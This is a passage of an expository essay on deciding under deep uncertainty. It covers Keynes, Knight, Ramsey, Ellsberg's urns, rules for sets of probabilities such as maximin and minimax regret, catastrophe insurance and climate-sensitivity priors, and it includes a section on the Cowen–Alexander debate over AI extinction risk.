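Here *p* is the probability of the good outcome, *q* is 1 − *p*, and *w* is the weight, from 0 to 1. For an even chance, *c* is 1/3 at full weight and 2/9 at half weight. The formula is little help with catastrophes. A poorly understood danger counts for less if the official applies the formula to the chance of disaster and for more if she applies it to the chance of escaping disaster, and the idea of weight gives her no reason to prefer either approach.

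### "We simply do not know"

Sixteen years after the *Treatise*, Keynes (1937) explained what he meant by "uncertain" knowledge in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article answering critics of his economic theory. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and even the weather is only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. His best-known remark on the subject, "We simply do not know," was about such matters, where he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability.

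The article is mainly about how people act anyway. Because they have to decide, they behave as if they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability. Keynes described three conventions that help them do this. First, they assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience suggests it is, and mostly ignore changes they cannot describe. Second, they assume that current prices and output reflect a correct view of the future. Third, they copy the majority because they distrust their own judgement.

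Keynes was describing investors, not advising them. He thought a view of the future based on so little knowledge could hold for a time and then collapse without warning, which helped explain why investment fluctuates so much. People who distrust their own forecasts hold money even though it earns nothing, and the interest they demand to part with it measures how uneasy they are.

Officials can fall back on similar conventions. They may treat a few quiet decades as normal, accept an estimate because it has been published, or choose a probability of 1% because other governments use it. If ten governments have copied the same figure from each other, their agreement adds no evidence for it.

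### Knight's classes of cases

Knight came to the problem through business and focused on whether a case belongs to a class of similar cases. The probabilities for a perfect die can be calculated without records because its faces are equally likely by construction, whereas a fire insurer has to group similar buildings to get the records it needs. Knight considered both kinds of probability measurable. He contrasted them with *estimates*, where there is no valid basis for grouping cases, as when a manufacturer decides whether to enlarge his factory.

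In Knight's account, a manufacturer who cannot calculate a probability still forms the best estimate he can, and he may also judge how likely it is to be right. Knight accepted that this judgement takes the form of a probability and matters greatly in practice. Unlike an insurer, though, the manufacturer has not counted any similar cases, and Knight thought it a serious mistake to confuse the two kinds of probability. An official's sincere belief that the probability of catastrophe is 5% is like the manufacturer's judgement.

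Keynes and Knight could disagree about the same case. Suppose a man of 60 applies for life insurance and his doctor reports a rare heart condition. The insurer can ignore the report and put him in the class of men aged 60, a known share of whom die each year, so Knight would call this risk. Keynes would ask how strongly everything known about this man, including the doctor's report, supports the conclusion that he will die within a year, and that question may have no numerical answer.

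Keynes and Knight would also describe further research differently. If the insurer collects records of several thousand people with the same heart condition, Knight would say that uncertainty has turned into risk. Keynes would say that the insurer now has a new probability based on more evidence, and that the old evidence did not support this number.

### Ramsey's objection and Keynes's answer

Ramsey (1922) objected to the logical relation on which Keynes's theory depends. His example used the claims "my carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". He thought that there is no probability of the first given the second, because the two are unconnected, but Keynes's axioms seemed to require one. Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, points out that Keynes had allowed elsewhere for probabilities that do not exist, so the example is a limited objection to his theory.

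Ramsey's point about numbers was harder to answer. If probabilities are logical relations, they might all have numerical values that we can't see because our logical insight is limited, just as a long sum has an answer before anyone works it out. Keynes had tried to rule this out by making probability partly relative to human powers of reasoning. Otherwise, he wrote, nobody could know which probabilities were justified. But making probability depend on human reasoning is hard to reconcile with his claim that it is objective.

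By 1926 Ramsey denied that Keynes's probability relations existed, writing that "there really do not seem to be any such things". He could not perceive them even between claims as simple as "this is red" and "that is red". He measured beliefs by bets instead, arguing that people bet all their lives. Someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run, and would stay at home if she thought that too unlikely.

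Letters quoted by Gerrard show that Keynes took these criticisms seriously from the beginning. In January 1922 he told Broad that Ramsey and other young men in Cambridge could raise "very damaging criticisms" but that he felt confident they were wrong. By 1926 he was telling his German translator that the ultimate theory might differ considerably from his own. Ramsey died in 1930, aged 26. In an essay on him published in 1933, Keynes accepted that probability concerns degrees of belief, that its rules only keep those beliefs consistent, and that the beliefs people start from may be a product of natural selection. "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right," he wrote. But he did not think Ramsey had managed to distinguish rational belief from belief in general.

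Scholars disagree about how much Keynes conceded to Ramsey. According to Gerrard's survey, Bateman holds that Keynes adopted a subjective view of probability and revised his view again around 1938. Carabelli calls the concession lip service. O'Donnell reads it as an admission only that Ramsey's results follow from his axioms. Runde and Davis think that Keynes abandoned the logical relations but still believed that many probabilities have no numerical value. Gerrard himself argues that Ramsey's main influence was philosophical and drew Keynes towards pragmatism, which explains a belief by the actions it leads to.

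O'Donnell's reading is hard to reconcile with Keynes's remark about natural selection, which is about where beliefs come from and does not follow from any axiom of probability. Runde and Davis fit better with what Keynes did next. His essay does not mention Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs by bets, and four years later he still denied that anyone could calculate the probability of a European war.

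### Three claims about missing numbers

Someone who says that nobody can give the probability of a catastrophe may mean that no such probability exists, that it exists but nobody knows it, or that no estimate is good enough to act on. Different arguments support each of these claims.

| Claim | Argument for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No number exists | Keynes: the evidence and the conclusion have no numerical relation | The lost *Waratah* |
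| Nobody knows the number | Knight: there are no similar cases to count. Ramsey in 1922: our logical insight is limited | A bent coin that nobody has tossed |
| No number is good enough to act on | The evidence has too little weight | An urn whose contents are unknown |

Broad stressed that Keynes's claim is much more radical than the familiar complaint that probabilities are hard to measure. He reported Keynes's view that this complaint is plausible only to someone who thinks probabilities are frequencies. Tossing a bent coin many times would show roughly how often it lands heads in the long run. But if the underwriters' evidence about the *Waratah* supported no numerical probability, there was no such number to find.

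If Ramsey was right that there are no logical relations, the claim that no number exists can rest instead on a person's own beliefs. The woman below the dam who refused to trade at any price between 2 and 10 euros has no exact degree of belief, although a Bayesian can still tell her to settle on one.

Not knowing a frequency is less of a problem for Bayesians, who average over its possible values. They can accept everything Knight says about classes of cases and still recommend the manufacturer's estimate as his best guide.

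In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue mainly that the available numbers are not good enough. They call uncertainty *resolvable* if someone can remove it by looking up the answer or represent it with a known probability distribution, and *radical* if neither is possible. One of their examples is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. His advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40%, or even lower, to 95%, and Obama summed up the position as fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he did not know and had to decide anyway.

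The advisers' disagreement may not have mattered. If the raid was worth its dangers at any probability above 25%, all these estimates were high enough to justify it. But if the probability had to exceed 60%, the president had to make a judgement that the evidence did not settle, whether or not he expressed it as a number.

### An argument from ignorance about AI

The economist Tyler Cowen applied this kind of scepticism to artificial intelligence in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism" towards predictions that AI will destroy humanity. On this view, extinction is a distant possibility, like every other specific scenario. He also thought that long arguments about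 the future push people towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how things are destroyed than how they hold together.

Cowen gave further reasons for going ahead. He imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He answered that staying put is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change that most Americans have known is ending anyway. He wrote that AI could bring immense benefits and help against other threats to humanity, whereas waiting might mean a more Chinese version of the same problem, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", although he supported AI safety research and had funded some of it.

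Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander wrote that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would have any idea what to expect, but that would be no reason to relax.

Alexander tried to find a better version of the argument and rejected three candidates. The first is that extinction is unlikely because none of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has caused it. He could answer that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a rate near 100%. Whether each successor wiped out its predecessor is open to dispute, but the difficulty of choosing the comparison remains. The second is that extinction is one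 of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a probability of 1%, but that figure depends on how the outcomes are listed. The third is that a danger nobody has proved has a probability of zero. Alexander recalled that early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors took the lack of studies on human transmission as a reason not to worry about it.

Alexander is right that agnosticism does not make extinction unlikely. Even if every specific scenario is improbable, many of them may end in extinction. Forty mutually exclusive routes to extinction, each with a probability of 1%, would add up to a probability of 40%. Calling extinction a distant possibility is a judgement about its probability, and Cowen needs a reason for it other than that nobody can predict the future.

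But the passages that Alexander quotes leave out Cowen's premise that standing still is impossible, and much of the case for going ahead depends on that premise. Alexander's own treatment of ignorance is also questionable. He holds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. This applies the principle of indifference to a statement and its negation, which led to contradictions in Keynes's example of the coloured book. Alexander does not rely on the principle for AI. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and presents this figure as the result of long thought.

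Cowen denies that anyone can foresee the effects of a radical technology, but his other premises require some of that foresight. He expects the good from the new technology to outweigh the bad considerably, and he expects waiting to help China. The end of stasis also doesn't show how fast to proceed. People may still be able to choose among ways of developing the technology, or have time to check its safety first.

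### Premises that turn ignorance into a decision

Suppose the two officials stop defending their estimates and agree that no probability between 0.01% and 10% is better justified than any other. The precaution still costs 20 units, and the catastrophe would still cause a loss of 1,000. One official thinks the government should not pay for the precaution, because it should spend money only on dangers that somebody has shown to be likely enough. The other thinks it should pay, because it should not expose people to a disaster unless somebody has shown it to be unlikely enough. They have the same evidence but disagree about who has the burden of proof.

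The episode summary for *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) reports Cowen as arguing that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain. People who agree with Keynes that we simply do not know can still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Someone who values liberty highly has a reason to put it on those who want restrictions, while someone who thinks companies should show their products to be safe before selling them would put it on the developers.

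A general rule against taking unknown risks does not settle the decision either, because a precaution can carry unknown risks too. Suppose the officials discover that their precaution might cause an accident with a loss of 500 units, and that the evidence again allows any probability from 0.01% to 10%. The expected loss is then between about 20 and 70 units if they pay for the precaution and between 0.1 and 100 if they don't, so the rule forbids both options. The same problem would arise for a pause in AI development if, as Cowen suggests, AI could help to prevent other catastrophes.

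The officials can find better premises by asking which act they could reverse. They have a reason to pay for the precaution now if they could get their money back later, and a reason to wait if the precaution is permanent and better evidence is likely to arrive well before the danger does.

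## Decision rules that do without a single probability

An official who cannot justify any one probability between 0.01% and 10% can still use the range. She replaces the single probability with a *set of probabilities*, containing every distribution consistent with her evidence, and then needs a rule for choosing between acts using the whole set. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such rules. Much of their work followed a puzzle about coloured balls, in which many people choose as if they had no single probability in mind.

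### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) asks readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds an unknown number of red balls, from 0 to 100, and the rest are black. The reader bets on a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, whichever urn they use. But most would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whether they have to bet on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits both preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn for red seems to think that red has a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn. If she also prefers the known urn for black, she seems to think the same about black, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

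Another of Ellsberg's examples uses only one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer "red" to "black", and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for the three colours. The first preference requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first. The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle, because the last two bets are the first two with $100 added if the ball is yellow. In both cases people choose the bet whose chance of winning they know exactly. Economists call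 this preference *ambiguity aversion*.

Knight had considered almost the same comparison and thought that someone who did not know the mixture would have to bet as if the colours were equally likely. Ellsberg found that many people do not feel they have to bet this way. He gathered their answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but he also cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes the phenomenon as ubiquitous in the real world.

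Many people still bet on red from the known urn if it has only 49 red balls, but they switch to the unknown urn when the known odds are bad enough. A small minority prefer the unknown urn even before the known odds worsen. Others, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms.

It is harder to say whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Many of the people Ellsberg asked, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, stood by their choices after he showed them that these conflicted with the axioms. The choices were therefore probably not careless errors, but thoughtful people can persist in a mistake. The statistician Howard Raiffa thought that people might need more practice in following the axioms.

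Another argument against avoiding the unknown urn is practical. If a player may choose her own colour, she can toss a fair coin to decide between red and black, which makes her chance of winning exactly 1/2 whatever the urn contains. An official cannot remove her uncertainty this way, because she cannot choose whether to bet for or against the catastrophe. Ellsberg, who made the common choices himself, did not claim to have shown that they were right, but he thought it out of the question to dismiss them as irrational.

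### Choosing with a range

In the running example, paying loses 20 units at every probability in the range, while not paying has an expected loss of 0.1 to 100 units.

The best-known rule for such cases is *worst-case expected loss*, for which Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided axioms in 1989. The official finds each act's highest expected loss across the probabilities in the set, then chooses the act for which that loss is lowest. It is 20 units if she pays and 100 if she does not, so she should pay. The rule also accounts for the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. A bet on red wins with a probability of 1/3, while a bet on black might have no chance. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with a probability of 2/3, while the probability for "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

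The official could instead use *minimax regret*, the rule of choosing the act with the smallest maximum regret. The *regret* of an act at a given probability is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best available act. If she pays, her regret is greatest at 0.01%, where she spends 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.1, so her maximum regret is 19.9. If she does not pay, her regret is greatest at 10%, where she accepts an expected loss of 100 that she could have avoided for 20, so her maximum regret is 80. Under this rule, she should again pay.

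An option that nobody takes can change which act minimax regret recommends. Suppose the government could also expand the dangerous activity, which would earn 100 units for certain but raise the loss in a catastrophe to 3,000. If the probability of catastrophe were 0.01%, expanding would be by far the best act, with an expected gain of 99.7 units. The maximum regret therefore rises to 119.7 for paying for the precaution and 99.8 for not paying, while the maximum regret of expanding is 180. Under this rule, the official should now refuse the precaution, even though she has learned nothing about the catastrophe and will not expand the activity. Ellsberg noted that people who follow this rule violate Savage's axiom that preferences form a complete ordering.

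A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz uses both ends of the range. The official gives a weight *α* to the worst expected loss and the remaining weight to the best. Not paying then scores

100*α* + 0.1(1 − *α*),

which is above 20 when *α* is greater than about 0.2. She should pay for the precaution unless she is fairly optimistic.

Ellsberg thought that looking only at the worst expectation would waste whatever evidence people have about the probabilities. His own rule averages the worst expectation with the expectation under a person's best estimate, giving the estimate more weight the more she trusts it. An official whose best estimate came from the log-uniform prior would have an expected loss of 14.5 units without the precaution, and on that estimate alone she would refuse it. Under Ellsberg's rule she should refuse only if she gives the estimate a weight above about 0.94. He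 pointed out that his rule tends to favour familiar practices with known risks, even high ones, over innovations whose effects are unclear. It could therefore count against a precaution that nobody has tried.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule. An act is *E-admissible* if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the set. Paying is best if the probability is 5%, and not paying is best if it is 0.1%, so the official may do either. Levi allowed her to choose between them using further tests that depend on her values.

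The *smooth ambiguity* model, which Peter Klibanoff and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses every probability in the set, not only the extremes. The official gives each probability a weight, calculates the expected loss at each, and then averages the results, counting high losses more heavily than their weights alone would. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter on the economist Lars Peter Hansen's website, derives a special case of this model from a contest with an imaginary opponent. The opponent tries to shift weight towards the worse probabilities, but faces a penalty that grows as the weights move away from the official's own.

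An official who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 5% has an average expected loss of 25.5 units. With a moderate penalty, the opponent might move the weights to 27% and 73%, and the expected loss after subtracting the penalty would be about 31 units. With a very heavy penalty, the figure stays near 25.5, and with none it rises to the worst case of 50. An official who rejects priors as arbitrary may object to this model too, because she must first put weights on the probabilities.

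In *robust decision making*, analysts look for an acceptable plan rather than the best one. They test a plan against many different models and assumptions, identify the conditions under which it fails, and revise it until it performs acceptably across most of them. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) describes a related idea for sets of probabilities, in which an act must meet a fixed standard at every probability in the set. If the government will tolerate an expected loss of up to 30 units, paying meets the standard and not paying fails it. Both acts fail if the limit is 10 units and pass if it is 100, so the official needs a reason for the limit she chooses.

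### Guarding against the worst outcome

Unlike all these rules, *maximin* makes no use of the fact that the probability is no higher than 10%. The rule is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The government can lose at most 20 units if it pays and 1,000 if it does not, so under maximin it should pay. Under maximin it should also pay 999 units for the same precaution, even if everyone agreed that the probability of catastrophe was one in a billion.

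The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice, but he called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances and gave three conditions for it. First, the chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of the probabilities she assigns. Second, she cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees. Third, the acts she rejects could have outcomes she could hardly accept. Rawls thought the case for maximin was clearest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

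Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, based a precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions. In his illustration, a person must choose between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If she has no idea of the chances and doesn't much need the extra $50, she should take the second option. Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because its effects could be catastrophic, the climate is too complex for anyone to give reliable probabilities for their size and timing, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

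Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, so that people need not guard against every imaginable disaster. This limit is sensible, but it brings probability back into the decision, because calling a threat unrealistic means judging its probability low enough to ignore.

Harsanyi and other economists objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would adopt maximin. For example, one option might offer a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while another offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option because its worst outcome is slightly better, but hardly anyone would choose it.

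Sunstein replies that this example supplies the probabilities that people lack under Knightian uncertainty, where someone who follows maximin is not ignoring favourable odds. But he accepts that the objection can work under bounded uncertainty, which is what the officials face. They know that the probability is at most 10%, so they know that their expected loss is at most 100 units. It would be very odd to give up 900 units to avoid that loss, as maximin requires.

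Sunstein has other doubts about maximin. If a precaution costs almost nothing, as Rawls's condition about gains suggests, the advice is trivial, because people would spend $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe without needing a theory. The precautions people argue about usually cost much more. Sunstein expects energy prices would rise sharply, and poverty and unemployment would increase, if governments did everything they could to remove the worst climate risks immediately.

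The costs of precaution add up when there are many dangers. Suppose a government faces fifty separate catastrophes like the one in the running example. Guarding against all of them would cost 1,000 units, as much as one catastrophe would. If the true probability of each were only 0.01%, the total expected loss from doing nothing would be 5 units. Sunstein imagines a society that spends so much on catastrophes of unknown probability that it has nothing left for other serious dangers, some of which have a 90% chance of happening.

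Maximin is no help if the precaution could also lead to an equal catastrophe. Suppose that both acts could lead to human extinction, after which nobody would care about the 20 units. The worst outcomes are then equally bad, so maximin ranks the acts equally even if extinction is a thousand times as likely under one of them. If the 20 units still counted, the result would be worse, because the official would have to refuse the precaution to save them, however much it reduced the danger. Worst-case expected loss can handle such cases when there are bounds on the probabilities. If the precaution removes the original danger but has at most a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units itself, its worst expected loss is 30 units, compared with 100 without the precaution.

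Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials can more often find a range, and he recommends break-even analysis for those cases. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without asking where in the range they fall. If a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, the government should not ban it. Break-even analysis doesn't settle the running example, because the 2% break-even probability lies inside the officials' range.

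Where break-even analysis fails, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. For example, a new technology might bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or a net loss of up to $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a country that can easily bear a loss of $10 million has little reason to impose one. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable if the worst case is a catastrophe of unknown probability and waiting for more evidence would be imprudent. This approach needs no probabilities, but it does require people to judge how much worse one outcome is than another, not just rank them.

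### Bets in sequence

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would never use a set of probabilities. Imagine a woman who cares only about money and who gives rain tomorrow a probability range of 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers her a bet in which she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry. Immediately afterwards, he offers her a second bet, in which she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. She knows that both offers are coming, and she learns nothing about the weather between them. If she accepts both bets, she gains $5 whatever happens.

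If she had a single probability of rain, she would accept the bet against rain if that probability was below 60% and the bet on rain if it was above 40%. At least one of these must be true, so she would never refuse both bets. But her range runs from below 40% to above 60%, so E-admissibility allows her to refuse the first bet and then the second. She would end up with nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person could do this.

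E-admissibility also permits the government's earlier mistake of refusing a precaution that costs 20 units and then buying an equally effective one for 40, because the break-even probabilities of 2% and 4% are both within the officials' range.

Elga considers several ways to tighten the rule. The woman could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%. But that gives her exact betting odds, and if her evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it is presumably also too vague for exact odds. Or she could narrow her range to match her latest choice, so that refusing the bet against rain leaves her with a range of 60% to 80%. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain, although her choice of coat is not evidence about the weather.

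The woman could also plan to accept the second bet if she refuses the first. Elga replies that when the second offer arrives, its consequences are the same as if the bookmaker had never offered the first. Since she cares only about money, he sees no reason for her to treat the two situations differently. This is the most doubtful step in the argument. People who keep to such plans avoid a loss that others suffer, and some philosophers think that is reason enough to keep to them.

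Levi had already seen that his rule permits such sequences, and he accepted it. He denied that a rational person must choose as if the same probability were correct in every decision, and regarded the demand as too rigid. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga assumes too much, and that people with sets of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. (This is Seamus Bradley, and the study of insurance is by Richard Bradley.)

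The argument fails against the rule of minimizing worst-case expected loss, as Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Under this rule, the woman would refuse either bet if it were offered alone, because the bet against rain has an expected loss of $5 if the probability of rain is 80%, and the bet on rain has an expected loss of $7.50 if it is 10%. But she can foresee that if she accepts the bet against rain, she will also accept the bet on rain, because together they guarantee her $5. If she refuses the first bet, she will refuse the second too and gain nothing, so she accepts both.

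Even if Elga's original argument succeeded, it would not help the two officials agree, because, as he stresses, it allows people with the same evidence to have different exact probabilities.

### Changing one's mind, and losing precision

Someone who judges options by their worst-case expected loss can end up reversing his own plans when he learns something new. Ellsberg's three-colour urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose a man holds a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is black or yellow. He prefers it to a ticket that pays the same on red or yellow, because his chance of winning is 2/3 and the other ticket's could be as low as 1/3. Someone then draws a ball and tells him that it is not yellow. His ticket now wins only if the ball is black, and the urn may contain no black balls. The other ticket still has at least a 1/3 chance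 of winning, because there are at most 60 black balls to the 30 red ones. He will therefore want to exchange his ticket for the other one.

If the ball had been yellow, both tickets would have paid $100, so the exchange would not have mattered. The man can therefore work out beforehand that hearing whether the ball is yellow will leave him no better off than holding the other ticket from the start. That ticket's worst-case expected value is $33, compared with $67 for his own. If he expects to make the exchange, he should pay up to $33 to avoid hearing about the ball. Elga notes that the rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Someone with a single probability would never have this reason to avoid free information, because by her own estimate it cannot make her decisions worse on average.

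The man could solve the problem by deciding at the start to keep his ticket and then keeping it. Likewise, before commissioning a study, a government could announce how it will respond to each possible result. That works only if ministers follow the announced plan when the result arrives, even though their own decision rule may then favour abandoning it.

Information can also make a range wider, which statisticians call *dilation*. Suppose an official puts the probability that a dam has a hidden crack at between 10% and 90%. A colleague tosses a fair coin where the official can't see it, so the official's probability of heads is exactly 1/2. An engineer who has seen the coin and inspected the dam offers to tell the official only whether exactly one of the statements "the coin landed heads" and "the dam has a crack" is true.

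If the engineer says the two claims are both true or both false, heads becomes exactly as likely as a crack, so its probability lies between 10% and 90%. If the engineer says only one is true, heads becomes as likely as *no* crack, and its probability again lies between 10% and 90%. The official therefore knows in advance that she will lose her exact probability for the coin, whatever the engineer tells her. It seems strange that learning something true is certain to make her less sure about the coin.

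A defender of sets of probabilities can reply that, after the engineer's answer, a bet on heads is a bet on whether there is a crack, and the official knows very little about that. The answer can change a Bayesian's probability of heads too. If she puts the probability of a crack at 20%, her probability of heads will move from 50% to either 20% or 80%. These two figures are equally likely and average 50%, so she expects no change overall. The official with a range cannot give a similar average. Dilation is therefore a real difference between the two approaches, but it is not obviously a fault in someone who had good reason to be vague about the dam.

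### How wide the set should be

The officials could agree on a rule and still disagree about the precaution, because the result depends on the ceiling of their range. In the table, the floor stays at 0.01% and the ceiling varies. The brackets show the score for not paying, then the score for paying, and lower is better.

| Rule | Ceiling of 1.5% | Ceiling of 3% | Ceiling of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
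| Worst-case expected loss | Do not pay (15, 20) | Pay (30, 20) | Pay (100, 20) |
| Minimax regret | Do not pay (0, 19.9) | Do not pay (10, 19.9) | Pay (80, 19.9) |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Do not pay (7.6, 20) | Do not pay (15.1, 20) | Pay (50.1, 20) |
| E-admissibility | Do not pay | Either | Either |

With a ceiling of 1.5%, the government should not pay under any of these rules, since the whole range is below the break-even probability. Under worst-case expected loss, it should pay once the ceiling passes 2%, and under minimax regret, once the ceiling passes about 4%. If one official defends a ceiling of 1.5% and her colleague prefers 3%, they still disagree, but now about the ceiling rather than a single probability.

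Statisticians can sometimes use data to set the range of probabilities. Martin and colleagues construct a set of probabilities from the data and choose the act with the lowest worst-case expected loss. They prove that this method rarely makes an act look much better than it would to someone who partly knew the truth, and that it becomes no more cautious than necessary when the sample is large. The second result doesn't help a government facing an unprecedented catastrophe, because the government has no large sample.

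Bradley examines the problem in companies that insure against hurricanes and earthquakes. An insurer holds enough capital to keep its probability of ruin below a chosen limit. For each new policy, it charges the expected loss plus an allowance for the extra risk. Both calculations require probabilities for rare and very destructive events, which have the least data. The standard database of hurricanes on the Atlantic coast of the United States has about 300 storms, of which only a third were major. Scientists have produced many models from such records, and a Florida commission used 972 of them in its 2007 assessment of the industry.

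The usual solution is to average the models, giving more weight to those that would have predicted past events well. Bradley thinks this makes sense only if the models rest on similar assumptions, which hurricane models often don't. The record is also too short to tell good models from bad ones, and there are so many ways of scoring them that one could justify almost any answer. Even after averaging, the companies that sell models give insurers different figures.

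Bradley finds that the rules for sets of probabilities do not solve the problem either, because none explains what determines the size of the set. Theorists have mostly left open whether the size should depend on the evidence or on the chooser's attitude to uncertainty. If an insurer includes every reasonable model, many of the rules lead to reserves and premiums too high for it to stay in business. It could include only the most reliable models, but then it would need to justify its cutoff.

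Bradley proposes ranking several nested sets of probabilities by confidence. The larger the set, the less precise its figures and the more confidence they deserve. In his illustration, scientists might say with low confidence that the probability of a flood is 25%, and with medium confidence that it is between 20% and 30%. Scientists rank the sets by the amount, quality and variety of the evidence, much as Keynes did with weight. The decision-maker chooses how much confidence to require, and may reasonably require more when the stakes are higher. She then applies one of the rules to the smallest set that reaches that level.

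For an insurer, this means holding enough capital to keep the probability of ruin below its limit under every distribution in the chosen set. Suppose its best estimates are the same for hurricane losses in Florida and earthquake losses in Pakistan, but the evidence about the earthquakes is much weaker. It will need a wider set of distributions for the earthquakes to reach the same confidence, so it should charge more to cover them. In another of Bradley's examples, a cautious insurer consults three models and needs about $10 million of capital, while a reinsurer that trusts one of them needs only $8 million. The insurer can gain by paying the reinsurer to take part of the risk.

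The officials could use the same method. Suppose scientists support a range of 0.5% to 1.5% with low confidence, 0.1% to 4% with medium confidence, and 0.01% to 10% with high confidence. The worst-case expected loss without the precaution is then 15, 40 or 100 units. The government should refuse to pay 20 units for the precaution if low confidence is enough, and should pay if it requires more. Officials who accept the scientists' ranking may still disagree about how much confidence to require, but they would be arguing about how cautious the government should be, which is a proper question for politicians, rather than about a probability that none of them can observe.

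Bradley's proposal is less helpful for the largest catastrophes. High stakes call for high confidence, which means using the widest range of probabilities, and scientists may find the upper limit of that range very hard to justify. If the precaution costs 20 units, worst-case expected loss favours paying whether the limit is 10% or 30%. If it costs 150 units, the government should refuse if the limit is 10% and pay if it is 30%.

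## Two published calculations that depend on the prior

Analysts who use a single prior also have to choose the range of possibilities it covers and the scale on which to spread their belief. These choices greatly affected two well-known calculations. One estimates how much the Earth will warm, a question on which scientists have far more evidence than the two officials have. The other is an economist's estimate of how much to spend on preventing AI from causing human extinction, and there is hardly any evidence for its inputs.

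### Priors for global warming

*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. A doubling traps roughly 4 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the planet warms until it radiates that much more heat back to space. The *feedback parameter* is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the planet radiates for each degree Celsius of warming, so sensitivity is about 4 divided by the feedback parameter. A feedback parameter of 1.33 gives a sensitivity of 3 degrees, and halving it to 0.67 doubles the sensitivity to 6 degrees.

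Suppose a scientist knows only that sensitivity lies between 1 and 20 degrees. If she spreads her belief evenly over sensitivity, she gives a 74% probability to values above 6 degrees, which make up 14 of the 19 degrees in the range and imply warming that almost everyone would consider disastrous. She could instead spread her belief evenly over the feedback parameter, which is proportional to the reciprocal of sensitivity. The same range then runs from 0.2 to 4 watts, and sensitivities above 6 degrees fall between 0.2 and 0.67, so she gives them a probability of only 12%. As with the iron cubes, a prior that is uniform on one scale is far from uniform on the other.

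David Frame and colleagues defended the uniform prior over sensitivity in a 2005 paper. They wanted to report what someone with no prior knowledge of sensitivity could learn about it from a study, and they thought such a person should spread her belief evenly over the quantity she wants to estimate. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, used a uniform prior in its 2007 report. The choice also looked cautious, because it did not rule out high values in advance.

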